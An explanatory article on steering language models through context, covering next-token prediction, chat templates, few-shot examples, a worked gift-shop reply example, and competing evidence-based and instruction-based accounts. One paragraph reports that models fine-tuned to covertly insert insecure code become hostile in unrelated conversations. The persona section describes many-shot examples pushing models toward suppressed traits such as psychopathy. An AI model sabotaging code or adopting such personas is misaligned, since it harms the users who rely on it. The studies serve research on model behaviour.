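# Steering a language model through its context: opening frames, consistent examples and matched style

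## How a prompt shapes what a language model writes

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Its context is everything available to it when it makes a prediction: a developer's instructions, the conversation so far, any examples or documents, and the text it has already produced. Changing the context changes the predictions, so anyone who writes a prompt can steer the output towards a particular task, format, stance, character or voice. This kind of steering does not change the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training.

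Much of the steering happens without instructions to the model. A writer can open with a frame that establishes what kind of text follows, show consistent examples, or write in the tone they hope to get back. Researchers and developers disagree about how well these methods work and why.

### Predicting the next token

Language models process text as tokens, which OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes as small units of text such as a word or a piece of a word. Given a context, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, gives a simplified example with the words "So long and thanks for", where "all" has a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A real model spreads its probabilities over many thousands of tokens, most of which have a probability close to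 zero.

A decoding method then picks the next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, while sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. The University of Washington's *Large Language Models*, a lecture from a 2026 computer science course, shows the difference with a sentence that begins "The city of Paris is". Greedy decoding continues with "the capital of France". Sampling from the whole distribution can produce "accordion Tuesday gravel", because thousands of very unlikely tokens add up to a real chance of drawing one. Sampling only from the most likely tokens, which together hold 90 per cent of the probability, gives "known for its stunning architecture".

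A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the distribution before the draw. If *s*(*w*) is the model's raw score for token *w*, the probability at temperature *T* is

P(*w*) = exp(*s*(*w*)/*T*) / Σ exp(*s*(*w′*)/*T*),

where the sum runs over all tokens. If the textbook's four probabilities hold at a temperature of 1, then a temperature of 0.5 lifts "all" from 0.44 to about 0.58, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to about 0.35. Not every model still offers the setting. Claude Sonnet 5, from the AI company Anthropic, ignores it, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*.

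The model adds each token it samples to the context, then predicts the next one. If it samples "all" after "So long and thanks for", it makes its next prediction from "So long and thanks for all". A random choice early in a reply can therefore affect what follows. If a letter happens to begin "We regret to inform you", the second sentence is more likely to be stiff. Because of this randomness, the same prompt gives different replies on different runs, so a single good reply is poor evidence that the prompt works.

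### Base models and assistants

Developers build a chat assistant in two stages. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the first, pre-training, in which a model learns to predict how documents such as books, news articles, code and web forum conversations continue. A model that has gone through only this stage is called a base model, and all it does is continue text. *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, the RLHF Book's chapter on the later stage, gives "The capital of the United States is" as a typical prompt for a base model. Questions work less well as prompts. The book's Manning edition points out that a base model given "What is the boiling point of water?" might continue with related but unhelpful text. On a page of quiz questions, for example, the text most likely to follow a question is another question.

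The right context can still make a base model act as an assistant. Marks and colleagues describe how Askell and colleagues did this in 2021 by putting fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request and letting the model continue the transcript. Context steered the model without any change to its weights, because after fourteen helpful answers, another was the most probable continuation. Companies no longer rely on the prompt for this.

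Developers now add post-training, in which they run the model on dialogues and adjust its weights so that the assistant's replies come closer to what they want. Marks and colleagues argue that this refines one of the many characters the model learned to simulate in pre-training, and that the model still works by predicting text. They are unsure how complete this account is.

Post-training gives a model defaults, the ways it writes or behaves when the context doesn't specify otherwise. Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting best practices*, says that current Claude models write mathematics in LaTeX, a typesetting code, unless the prompt asks for plain text. They may also skip the summary after using a tool, and Claude Opus 5 writes longer replies than earlier models. Some developers also train a stable persona into the model's weights. The RLHF Book's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*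 calls this "character training" and reports that it holds up better than asking for a persona in the prompt. A prompt for a post-trained model therefore works with or against existing defaults. For example, a request for brevity has to change Opus 5's replies more than those of a model that was already terse.

Developers intend some defaults to be easy to override. The lowest tier of rules in the 2025 Model Spec consists of "guidelines", which cues in the context can override implicitly. For example, a user who wants a realistic pirate has lifted the guideline against swearing. OpenAI replaced that version in October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the new version drops most of the detailed style guidance and adds a subsection on how conversations, memories and other contextual evidence should inform a model's understanding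 of what people want. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. These documents describe how OpenAI intends its models to behave, and the company wrote in the 2025 version that its production models did not yet fully match the document.

### How a chat reaches the model

A language model receives a chat as one long string of tokens, though the screen shows separate turns. *Chat templates*, documentation from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, explains how software builds this string. The software takes a list of messages, each with a role, and joins them end to end, usually with special markers to show where a message starts or stops and whose it is. Two models built from the same base model can use different markers, and using the wrong ones makes performance drastically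 worse. For many models, the software also adds a final marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without that marker, the model, which works by continuing the text it is given, may extend the user's message instead of answering it.

Message roles are much the same across providers. A system message, usually the first, holds the developer's standing instructions. User messages come from the person chatting, assistant messages are the model's replies, and tool messages return the results of programs such as a web search. OpenAI splits the system role in two, reserving "system" messages for itself and giving application developers a "developer" message. It also ranks developer messages above user messages and gives assistant and tool messages no authority. This ranking determines which instructions take priority, but text without authority can still affect the next prediction because it is in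 the context.

According to the OpenAI document, developers may send assistant messages that the model never wrote, so they can steer it by supplying earlier turns of the conversation. If they leave the last of those messages unfinished, a model that allows it will continue from the middle of the sentence. This technique is called prefill, and recent Claude models no longer accept it.

### Learning without training

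In-context learning is a change in a model's behaviour in response to material in its context, with no change to its weights. "Learning" is a loose term for this, because the change doesn't last once the context is gone. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) use "in-context learning" broadly in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, to cover the effects of instructions and dialogue as well as examples.

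The best-known case is few-shot examples, which are sample inputs with the desired outputs, placed in the prompt before the real input. A prompt with none is zero-shot. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering*, another guide for developers, includes a prompt with three product reviews labelled Positive, Neutral and Negative, which the model should follow when labelling new reviews. But the prompt also includes an explicit instruction to answer with only one of those three labels, so a correct answer can't show whether the examples or the instruction produced it. Most practical prompts combine examples with instructions, which is one reason the disagreement about steering has lasted.

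### One complaint, four prompts

Suppose a customer writes to a small shop on Friday because a birthday present due on Tuesday hasn't arrived. The owner wants a language model to draft the reply in short, plain, warm sentences. The owner could ask for that style directly, but the four invented prompts below leave the instruction out to show how the rest of the context might affect the reply.

An opening frame is text near the start that establishes what kind of text this is:

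> Letters to Marlow's, a two-person gift shop. Jo answers every one herself, the way she'd talk to a neighbour.

The complaint follows, and then the words "Jo's reply". The prompt doesn't specify a tone, but people who write to neighbours tend to be brief and kind. The frame could also be the first words of the reply: "Oh, I'm so sorry. And for a birthday, too."

The next prompt has no opening frame. It shows three earlier complaints, each answered in the tone the owner wants, and ends with the complaint about the late parcel. The middle column of this table contains those answers, and the right-hand column is for the contradictory version.

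| Earlier complaint | Consistent examples | Contradictory examples |
|---|---|---|
| The jumper is too small. | I'm sorry it doesn't fit. Send it back and we'll post the next size up. The postage is on us. | I'm sorry it doesn't fit. Send it back and we'll post the next size up. The postage is on us. |
| My mug arrived cracked. | Oh, what a shame. A new one is on its way. Keep the old one for pens. | We acknowledge receipt of your correspondence. Claims for damage in transit are subject to assessment under our terms of sale. |
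| Where is my refund? | You're right, and I'm sorry. I sent it this morning. You should have it by Monday. | Yikes!!! The refund gremlins strike again. Sit tight, superstar! |

The consistent answers share a tone but differ in almost everything else. OpenAI and Anthropic both advise developers to vary their examples, and Anthropic does so partly to keep Claude from picking up unintended patterns. Even this small set has such a pattern, because every answer includes a promise that the problem is practically solved. A model that copied this would tell the customer that her parcel is on its way, though nobody at the shop knows whether it is.

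Style matching is the third method. The owner writes the request itself in the voice she wants back:

> Hi! Could you write back to this lady for me? Her parcel's three days late. It was a birthday present, poor thing. Thank you.

Anthropic recommends something similar for formatting. Its guide suggests that removing markdown (the symbols that produce headings, bold type and bullet points) from a prompt can reduce markdown in the reply. The same approach may not work for qualities of tone such as warmth.

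With the answers in the right-hand column, the prompt gives the model contradictory context. One answer is kind, one could have come from a legal department, and one tries much too hard. The model might imitate the nearest example, blend all three, or fall back on its trained default as if the examples had no bearing on tone. Examples can vary without causing this problem when the input explains the variation, as each review explains its label in OpenAI's review prompt. Here, nothing about a cracked mug explains why its owner gets a legalistic answer.

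### Measuring the push

These prompts steer the model if they change how often its outputs go in the chosen direction. The simplest measure compares the share of outputs that do so with and without the steering text. The shop owner could have the model write 100 replies to a bare request and 100 more with the consistent examples in place. She would need a rule for which replies count. A reply might pass if it has no sentence over fifteen words and a reader who doesn't know which prompt produced it judges it warm. If 30 replies pass without the examples and 80 pass with them, the examples have raised the share by 50 percentage points.

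The figure of 80 means little without the pass rate of the model's trained default. If the default already passes 78 times in 100, the prompt has barely changed what the model writes. With samples of this size, even a gap of five or six points can easily be due to chance.

Bigelow and colleagues avoided the randomness of sampled answers by measuring the probabilities a model gave to "Yes" and "No" when asked whether it would say a given statement. Each persona they tested, such as psychopathy or moral nihilism, had 1,000 of these questions. The answer that fitted the persona was "Yes" for half of them and "No" for the rest, so a model that simply became more agreeable would not appear to match the persona better. The researchers then put up to 128 answered questions in the context and tracked the probability of the fitting answer.

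The design is clean, but it limits how widely the results apply. Bigelow and colleagues chose behaviours that models rarely show by default but can pick up almost completely within 128 examples, and their main results come from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. The shop's problem looks different because the model's default may already be partway to the target, and no single token determines whether a letter is warm.

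### Three views of why it works

One view is that every part of the context, including the parts that aren't instructions, is evidence of what kind of text this is, and the model continues the text accordingly. Another view is that explicit instructions matter most, because post-training has taught models to do what the prompt asks. On this view, frames, examples and tone matter mainly where the request leaves something open. The sceptical view is that context does change the output, but often through surface features such as wording, layout and order, and that the effects are shallow and hard to predict from one prompt or model to the next.

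The parcel complaint is enough to test them against each other. One test is whether the model learns kindness from three kind replies or only learns to write three sentences. Another is whether turning one of the three into a legal notice reduces the share of warm replies slightly or sharply, and whether a single line asking for warmth would restore it. The same example can test whether the frame about Jo and her neighbours still holds ten messages later, and whether the model follows the system message or the examples when the first asks for formality and the second are chatty. It can also test whether a prompt in a warm voice produces warmer replies or just fewer bullet points.

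## The view that context is evidence about what comes next

To predict the next token well, a base model has to infer what kind of document it is continuing. Its only clues are the earlier tokens, and the same few words can open a legal notice or a ghost story. People who hold the evidence view think that this habit of inference, which comes from pre-training, explains how all steering through context works. In their view, the frame about Jo and her neighbours works for the same reason as "Once upon a time", because both make some continuations likely and others unlikely. An instruction does this too, since a request for a warm letter is usually followed soon after by a warm letter.

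This view is appealing because it explains the effects of frames, examples, tone and instructions with one mechanism. But it can explain too much, since almost any change in a model's output can be described after the fact as a response to evidence. The view is therefore most interesting where its proponents have made numerical predictions that could turn out wrong.

### Finding a task the model already knows

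In 2020 OpenAI introduced GPT-3, the base model that made few-shot prompts famous, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, thought that "learners" was often the wrong word. A handful of translated sentences isn't enough to teach French, so if GPT-3 translates better after ten of them, it must already be able to translate French, and the examples must have made clear that a translation comes next. Reynolds and McDonell called this locating a task.

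They tested the idea on French-to-English translation, using BLEU, a score for how closely a translation's wording matches a reference. On the larger of two versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's zero-shot prompt scored 18.7 when they reran it, and adding ten examples in OpenAI's format raised this to 27.9. They then tried a prompt with no examples, only the label "French:", the sentence, and the label "English:". It scored 33.3, so changing the layout improved the score more than adding ten examples did. On the smaller version, the plain layout scored 23.5, slightly below the 25.1 for OpenAI's ten examples.

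When OpenAI's zero-shot prompt failed, GPT-3 often didn't translate at all. It would write another French sentence, or print blanks as if for a student to fill in. Both are sensible ways to continue a page headed "Translate French to English", which might well be an exercise sheet. Reynolds and McDonell concluded that a good prompt has to fit the continuation the writer wants and be inconsistent with others. The label "English:" makes more French unlikely. A long run of examples also makes unwanted continuations unlikely, since after many translated pairs anything except another pair would be odd.

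Adding a single example to the plain layout lowered the larger model's score from 33.3 to 27.6, because GPT-3 tended to treat the example as the start of a story and carry its content into the answer. With ten examples, the score was back at 33.4. On the evidence view, a model should make such mistakes when it has only one example, because one example leaves open which of its features matter.

The test covered one translation task on two versions of one model, and post-training has since taught models to treat "Translate French to English" as a request, so its scores have held up less well than the reasoning.

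### The concept behind the examples

In the same year, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) gave the idea a mathematical form in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. Their opening example is a prompt that reads "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish", although nothing in the prompt states that the answer should be a nationality. Short biographies tend to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation, and GPT-3 was trained on many of them, so it can complete the line if it recognises the text as biographical.

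Xie and colleagues call the hidden fact about what kind of text this is a latent concept. If a model has learned from documents that each follow one concept, its prediction takes this form:

P(output | prompt) = Σ P(output | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt),

where the sum runs over all the concepts. The prediction is an average of what would come next under each concept, and each concept's weight is its probability given the prompt. As consistent examples accumulate, the weight gathers on the concept they share, and the predictions from the other concepts fade out. Nobody has to program the model to do this. For text that really does come from hidden concepts, averaging in this way is simply what accurate prediction is, and this is the best argument the view has.

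Few-shot prompts pose a difficulty for this view because they look very little like ordinary documents. In a biography, "Mahatma Gandhi" doesn't usually follow "German", so each join between two examples is misleading evidence. Xie and colleagues proved that a model will still infer the right concept, given enough examples, if the information inside each example outweighs the noise from the joins. Longer examples help because they hold more evidence per join. Both the inputs and the answers provide evidence. For instance, the names in the prompt suggest that it is about people.

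The proof assumes that the model has learned its training text perfectly and that the text contained the right concept. To see what happens with real training, the researchers generated about ten million tokens of artificial text from five concepts and trained small models on it. Accuracy rose with the length of the examples and with their number, up to 64. When the training text had only one concept, or random transitions between tokens, the models didn't learn from examples. They also failed on concepts missing from the training text, which matters for whether examples can teach a new rule.

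Some results fit this view less well. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 per cent, and in some settings a prompt with no examples beat one with a few. Xie and colleagues suspect that the strange layout of a few-shot prompt is distracting until there are enough examples to compensate. This is plausible and agrees with Reynolds and McDonell's result for a single translated sentence.

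### Characters as concepts

A latent concept can be the person who is writing as well as a task. Marks and colleagues, whose persona selection model treats the assistant as one of many characters a model can produce, credit this idea to several earlier writers, including Andreas and the pseudonymous janus, both writing in 2022. A popular version from that time describes a language model as a simulator, something like a set of physical laws for text. Many different characters can appear under those laws, just as many orbits are possible under the same gravity. The prompt sets up the starting situation, and each sampled token moves it forward. "Simulator" here means only that repeated sampling continues a text according to learned regularities, not that the model contains a working copy of the world.

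Marks and colleagues illustrate the point with a story continued by the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5. Linda asks David, a former colleague, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. In the model's continuation, David writes her a lukewarm reference. A predictor would have been unlikely to produce this without taking into account what David wanted and what Linda didn't know.

They extend the same reasoning to post-training. Every training dialogue is evidence about the assistant's character, because it raises the probability of the kinds of people who would give that reply. This explains why a model trained to slip insecure code into its answers to ordinary requests can become hostile in conversations unrelated to code. Someone who sabotages a colleague's program is more likely than most people to be malicious in general. When the training requests openly ask for insecure code,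 the hostility doesn't spread, because writing the same code on request reveals nothing about the writer's character.

If context is evidence about what comes next, prompt writers can expect a curt letter headed "What we used to send" to push the next reply towards curtness much less than the same letter with no heading.

Research on models' internals also supports this view. Chen and colleagues (2025), cited by Marks and colleagues, found directions in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. System prompts, examples in the context and training data all move the model along these directions. This suggests that examples do more than lead a model to copy their wording, since copying alone would probably not move it along the same directions as training does.

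The persona account is harder to test when models behave in ways no character would. When asked "Is 3 + 5 = 8?", Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that the equation was correct, answered that it was incorrect, and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model tried and failed to combine two expectations about the assistant: that it says "No" to questions like this and that it knows arithmetic. They may be right, but if we treat every inhuman answer as a failed attempt to play a human-like character, very little could count against the account.

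*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) proposes that all contexts share a default persona and that particular contexts bring out local personas on top of it. The default still influences behaviour while a local persona is active. The paper studies fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrow set of texts, so it is only indirect evidence about prompts. If the same holds for prompts, a character set up by a prompt would keep something of the model's trained default.

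### Turning evidence into a formula

Bigelow and colleagues give prompt writers a quantitative version of this view by reducing it to two concepts: a target, such as a persona, and its complement, which covers every way of answering that doesn't fit the target. They use "belief" for the probability the model assigns to the target concept, and they assume it equals the probability that the model's answer fits the target.

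Bayes' rule gives the odds of the target after the model has processed the context. They equal the odds beforehand, multiplied by how much more probable the context is under the target than under the complement. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition:

log-odds after the context = log-odds before it + log [P(context | target) / P(context | complement)].

Log-odds of zero mean a probability of 50 per cent, +2 means about 88 per cent, −2 about 12 per cent and −4 about 2 per cent. Evidence of a given strength moves the log-odds by the same amount wherever they start, but it moves the probability a lot in the middle of the range and very little near 0 or 100 per cent.

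The log-odds before any examples are the prior, which Bigelow and colleagues write as *b*. For a persona that post-training has suppressed, *b* is well below zero.

The remaining term is the evidence, which comes from the examples in the context, each a question with an answer. Following earlier research on how people learn categories, Bigelow and colleagues lower a concept's score by a fixed amount for every answer that conflicts with it. In their experiments, every answer fits the target and conflicts with the complement, so only the complement's score falls. The evidence for the target should therefore grow in proportion to the number of examples.

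Real models don't behave quite like that. Earlier work had found that models get better at predicting each new example, but at a slowing rate. The loss on the *n*th example, a measure of how badly the model predicts it, falls towards its floor roughly as *A*/*n*^α, where *A* and α are constants and α lies between 0 and 1. Adding up this quantity over *N* examples gives approximately

*A*/(1 − α) × *N*^(1−α).

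Bigelow and colleagues use this slower total in place of *N*. They write γ for the constant in front, which sets how strong the evidence is, and arrive at

log-odds = *b* + γ*N*^(1−α).

A further term, *a* × *m*, represents activation steering, in which researchers add a vector of strength *m* to the model's activations. This shifts the log-odds by the same amount whatever the context contains.

Bigelow and colleagues base the discount for later examples on observations of how models behave, rather than deriving it from Bayes' rule. An ideal Bayesian reasoner would give the fiftieth independent example as much weight as the first.

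The logistic function converts log-odds back into a probability:

P(target) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*b* + γ*N*^(1−α)))).

The probability passes 50 per cent when the log-odds reach zero. If *b* is negative, that happens at

*N*\* = (−*b*/γ)^(1/(1−α)),

which Bigelow and colleagues call the crossover point. If *b* is already positive, the model favours the target without any examples and there is nothing to cross.

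### A target sixteen examples away

Suppose *b* = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. The log-odds are then −4 plus the square root of the number of examples, so the crossover comes at 4² = 16 examples.

| Examples | Log-odds | Probability of the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 2% |
| 1 | −3 | 5% |
| 4 | −2 | 12% |
| 9 | −1 | 27% |
| 16 | 0 | 50% |
| 25 | +1 | 73% |
| 36 | +2 | 88% |
| 64 | +4 | 98% |

Bigelow and colleagues describe behaviour that changes slowly at first, then rapidly, and then levels off. With these numbers, whether the change looks rapid depends on how one counts examples. The climb is fairly steady when examples are added one at a time, with each of the first 25 adding between 2 and 3.5 percentage points. But people who experiment with prompts often double the number of examples instead. Going from one example to two adds about 2 points, and going from 16 to 32 adds 34, so the same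 climb looks sudden on a chart with a logarithmic axis.

The slow start is much more noticeable when the target has a lower starting probability. With *b* = −8, that probability is about 0.03 per cent. Sixteen examples raise it only to 2 per cent, and it takes 64 to reach 50 per cent. With *b* = −2, the probability starts at 12 per cent and reaches 50 per cent after four examples. When α is 0.5, doubling the size of *b* quadruples the number of examples needed to reach 50 per cent.

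### How well the formula fits

For their main tests, Bigelow and colleagues used five of the yes-or-no persona question sets, with 25 numbers of examples between 0 and 128. For each number, they drew 100 random sequences of examples and averaged the probability of the fitting answer. They repeated this at 29 strengths of activation steering, which gave 725 averages for each persona and model. They fitted the four constants *a*, *b*, γ and α to those averages.

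The formula predicted behaviour very well on data left out of the fitting. For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between predicted and actual behaviour was 0.98 overall and 0.97 for the crossover points. Two other small models gave similar results: 0.98 and 0.91 for Qwen-2.5-7B, and 0.97 on both measures for Gemma-2-9B. All three models had gone through post-training, so the pattern isn't limited to base models.

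Another task used sentences from financial news instead of personas. A model would normally label these Positive, Neutral or Negative, but the researchers rotated the labels so that each kind of sentence got the wrong one. They then tested how many wrongly labelled examples the model needed before it adopted the new scheme. It needed far more than it had for the personas, as expected, because the scheme contradicts the ordinary meaning of the words. The correlation was 0.96, but it dropped to 0.87 for traits that models already tend to show, such as an interest in science or music.

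Four constants are few for describing 725 averages, but it is easy to read too much into the correlation of 0.98. The formula predicted results at steering strengths that Bigelow and colleagues had left out of the fitting, usually three neighbouring ones at a time. They didn't hold out the longer contexts, so the result doesn't show that someone could measure a model at four and eight examples and predict what it would do at 64, which is what a prompt writer would most like to know. The models also gave the answer that fit the context almost every time over much of the range, and such long flat stretches make a high correlation easier to get. The researchers adjusted the weights in their fitting to limit this imbalance.

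A good fit can't settle whether the model is weighing evidence, either, since other processes also produce S-shaped curves. Two papers from May 2026 address this problem in different ways. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) applies the same kind of curve to models that learn the structure of a graph from their context, and tests whether they infer that structure or copy recent tokens. It checks whether models initially give complicated structures a lower probability than simple ones, a difference that copying alone could not produce.

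*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) measures the model's belief from its internal activations rather than its answers. The context was a list of first-person statements by one persona, and the prompt asked for another statement. For one of the personas that Bigelow and colleagues had used, the measured belief in that persona rose from 0.33 to 0.95 as statements accumulated. This is valuable support because it comes from a separate measurement and a task closer to ordinary writing than answering "Yes" or "No".

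### What a prompt writer should expect

If the formula is roughly right, a few examples can raise the probability of success without visibly changing the replies. In the table above, four examples raise it from 2 to 12 per cent. A developer who then samples ten replies has more than a one-in-four chance of seeing no successes, and may well abandon a prompt that needed another dozen examples. This applies mainly to unusual directions. When a direction is already likely, the prompt starts near or past the crossover, and most of a long list of examples is wasted.

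How much a set of examples raises the pass rate depends on where the model starts. In the gift shop's invented figures, 30 of 100 replies passed the owner's test without examples and 80 passed with three examples. In log-odds, the pass rate rose from about −0.8 to 1.4, a gain of 2.2. If the same three examples supplied the same evidence to two other models, one that starts at 2 per cent would reach only 16 per cent, and one that starts at 78 per cent would reach 97 per cent. The three gains would be 50, 14 and 19 percentage points, although the strength of the evidence was the same each time. Log-odds are therefore a better measure for comparing prompts across models.

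Bigger models may need fewer examples. When Bigelow and colleagues tried the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, it began to match the personas after only a few, and the formula still fitted with a correlation of 0.98. Either a less negative *b* or a larger γ would produce this. It would be a mistake to apply the example counts from an 8-billion-parameter model to the far more capable models of late 2026.

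This view also helps in choosing examples. The evidence a text gives for a direction is the ratio of how likely the text is with that direction to how likely it is without it, so text that is equally likely either way contributes nothing. For example, "Thank you for your letter" can open a kind reply or a cold one. Among the personas, narcissism needed more examples than the others and responded less to steering. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that its questions may carry a weaker signal.

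This explains the problem with the shop's three consistent replies, which support "warm replies" and "replies that promise a quick fix" equally well. Thirty more like them would not help the model distinguish the two. One warm reply admitting that nobody knows yet where a parcel is would help more. This again follows Reynolds and McDonell's advice to choose text that clashes with the continuations you don't want.

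### Where the account is weakest

Allowing only two concepts simplifies the mathematics but makes the formula awkward for most other uses. A letter that isn't warm might be legalistic, jokey or bland, and the formula groups all of these into one alternative with a single prior. Even in the sentiment task, which had three labels, the researchers only measured movement between the normal labelling scheme and the rotated one. They list the restriction to two concepts as a limitation.

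Counting examples is also difficult when the context isn't made of examples, as with the frame about Jo. *Stories in Space* (2026) extends the belief account to free-form text and finds that a model's behaviour moves along smooth paths through a space with only a few dimensions. But it also reports that the amount of evidence varies enormously with the text, which makes the accumulation hard to model directly. For most real prompts, then, nobody can supply the *N* in the formula, and a writer can use it for little more than reasoning about whether a context gives more or less evidence.

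Another problem is that Bigelow and colleagues' formula fits averages over many contexts better than it fits the raw data. They note this and compare it to the way a crowd can behave more rationally than its members. A shop owner, however, has one prompt with one set of examples in one order, and she may learn little about it from averages over 100 random sequences. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, summarise several studies that support this concern. Falck and colleagues found that models' predictions change with the order of data when order should make no difference. Kossen and colleagues found that models weight evidence by its position in the context. Chlon and colleagues concluded that models are Bayesian only on average across orderings. This may be good enough for a theory of what models do in general, but it is a serious weakness in a guide to a particular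 prompt.

Filbry and colleagues also directly tested whether models can update beliefs by Bayes' rule. In one task, a model plays Twenty Questions and revises its probabilities for which animal is the answer. In another, it classifies imaginary proteins from the results of imaginary experiments, so it can't rely on anything it remembers from training. The researchers compared the models' probabilities with those of an ideal Bayesian reasoner given the same evidence. Models generally broke Bayes' rule when they didn't reason step by step. With modern reasoning and the ability to run code, they did much better and could match the correct probabilities exactly on the easier problems.

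This is a mixed result for the evidence view. Writing a program to apply Bayes' rule shows that a model knows the rule, but does not prove that its next-token predictions follow it. The failures without reasoning do not refute Xie and colleagues, whose claim concerns the predictions themselves, not the probabilities a model reports when asked. They do rule out the looser claim that a language model applies Bayes' rule well to everything in its context. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) finds that larger and more capable pre-trained models assign probabilities that agree better with the rule, a trend that may favour the evidence view.

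In the persona experiments, every example pointed in the same direction, so the formula's account of mixed evidence is still only an assumption. The contexts also consisted only of questions and answers, with no instruction telling the model which persona to adopt. Mixed evidence and instructions are both common in real prompts. Holders of the evidence view can treat an instruction as more evidence, but a single line such as "Reply warmly, in short sentences" may then have to count for as much as dozens of examples, and the formula gives no way to calculate how much.

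## The view that explicit instructions do most of the steering

People who hold the instruction view would advise the shop owner to skip the frame, the sample replies and the matching voice, and write "Reply warmly, in short sentences." They think a long list of examples often makes up for a vague request.

### Training a model to carry out requests

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the two usual steps of post-training. One is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model on requests paired with the replies they want. The model learns to predict those replies token by token, much as it learned to predict web pages. This step fits the evidence view easily, since the model is still learning which kinds of text tend to follow others.

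Reinforcement learning works differently. The model writes its own replies, and each one earns a reward, which often comes from a second model trained on people's preferences. DeepSeek's version samples a group of replies to the same prompt and calculates an advantage for each:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards,

where *r*ᵢ is the reward for reply *i*. Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely, while a penalty discourages the model from moving too far from a reference version of itself.

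Suppose a prompt asks for fewer than fifty words, and only one of four sampled replies is short enough. If a reply scores 1 for following the instruction and 0 otherwise, the short reply has an advantage of about 1.7 and each long one about −0.6. The model learns to avoid the long replies, even if they are closer to how such a text would normally continue.

What a model learns from training on written instructions carries over to new requests. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (Farajidizaji and Raina, 2026) cites FLAN, an early model that improved at tasks it had not been trained on after its developers trained it this way.

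DeepSeek's scores show how much depends on this training. All the R1 versions in this table started from the same base model. IFEval tests whether a model meets requirements that a program can check, such as a reply's length or the words it must contain. AIME is a mathematics competition.

| Version | What the latest training consisted of | IFEval | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Rewards for solving reasoning problems | 46.6% | 77.9% |
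| Dev1 | A small set of sample replies | 71.7% | 59.0% |
| Dev2 | Rewards for reasoning | 72.0% | 74.0% |
| Dev3 | Sample replies for reasoning and other tasks | 78.1% | 78.1% |
| R1 | Rewards for reasoning and general requests | 83.3% | 79.8% |

R1-Zero was already very good at competition mathematics, yet it met the requirements in fewer than half of the IFEval prompts. Between Dev1 and Dev2, rewards for reasoning added 15 points in mathematics and almost nothing on IFEval. A model can evidently improve a lot at reasoning without improving much at following instructions, so developers have to train for both. However, IFEval doesn't test qualities such as warmth.

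If holders of the evidence view count an instruction as very strong evidence, they concede much of the case for instructions, because a prompt writer could then ignore most of the weaker evidence. In practice, the two views differ on how much the rest of the context adds once the instruction is clear, and on whether the instruction still works when it goes against the model's usual behavior.

### What developers now advise

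OpenAI's guide to GPT-5 says the model follows instructions with "surgical precision", including instructions about tone and length. It also warns that contradictory prompts do more damage as a result. In one of its examples, the code editor Cursor had a prompt that told models to be "THOROUGH" and to get the "FULL picture" before replying. Earlier models needed this encouragement, but GPT-5 already gathered information without it, and on small tasks the same lines often made it search repeatedly for things it knew. After Cursor softened the wording, the model made better decisions about when to search.

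OpenAI went further in its guide for GPT-5.5, which Willison (2026) quoted that April. *Using GPT-5.5* tells developers to start again from the smallest prompt that does the job. Older prompts often spelled out every step because earlier models strayed from the task. The *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* says that with the new model this extra detail can add noise, limit the solutions the model considers and make its answers mechanical. OpenAI advises developers to describe the result they want and how to recognise it, and to keep words like "ALWAYS" and "NEVER" for rules that have no exceptions. Instructions still steer GPT-5.5, which follows prompts literally and thoroughly, so a leftover line that an older model might have neglected now has an effect.

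OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* reports that leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10 to 15 per cent and cut token use by 41 to 66 per cent in a sample of the company's internal tests of coding agents. Vaughan (2026), in *Outcome-First Prompting*, took this to mean that developers who kept their GPT-5.5-era instruction manuals were making their results worse. But OpenAI calls the ranges "directional" and asks developers to test changes on their own tasks. Its advice covers repeated instructions, repeated examples and wordy tool descriptions together, so the figures can't show which of these lowered the scores.

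In the same guide, OpenAI considers tone labels such as "friendly" ambiguous and recommends describing the choices that produce the tone, such as when to acknowledge a problem and whether to reassure. The shop owner could replace "be warm" with "Say sorry about the birthday before anything else, and don't promise a delivery date." The second half of that instruction also prevents the false promise that her three sample replies might have taught the model to make.

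OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* also relies on explicit instructions in its suggested prompt for everyday writing. The prompt tells the model to use the active voice and the user's own terminology and to put the key points first, but it contains no sample of good prose.

Even a good instruction can go out of date when the model changes. GPT-5.6 tended to be more concise than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI warned that "Be concise" could make its replies too brief. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes GPT-6 Astra as tending towards detailed, formatted replies. GPT-6.2 Astra is concise again, so developers should reconsider the instruction.

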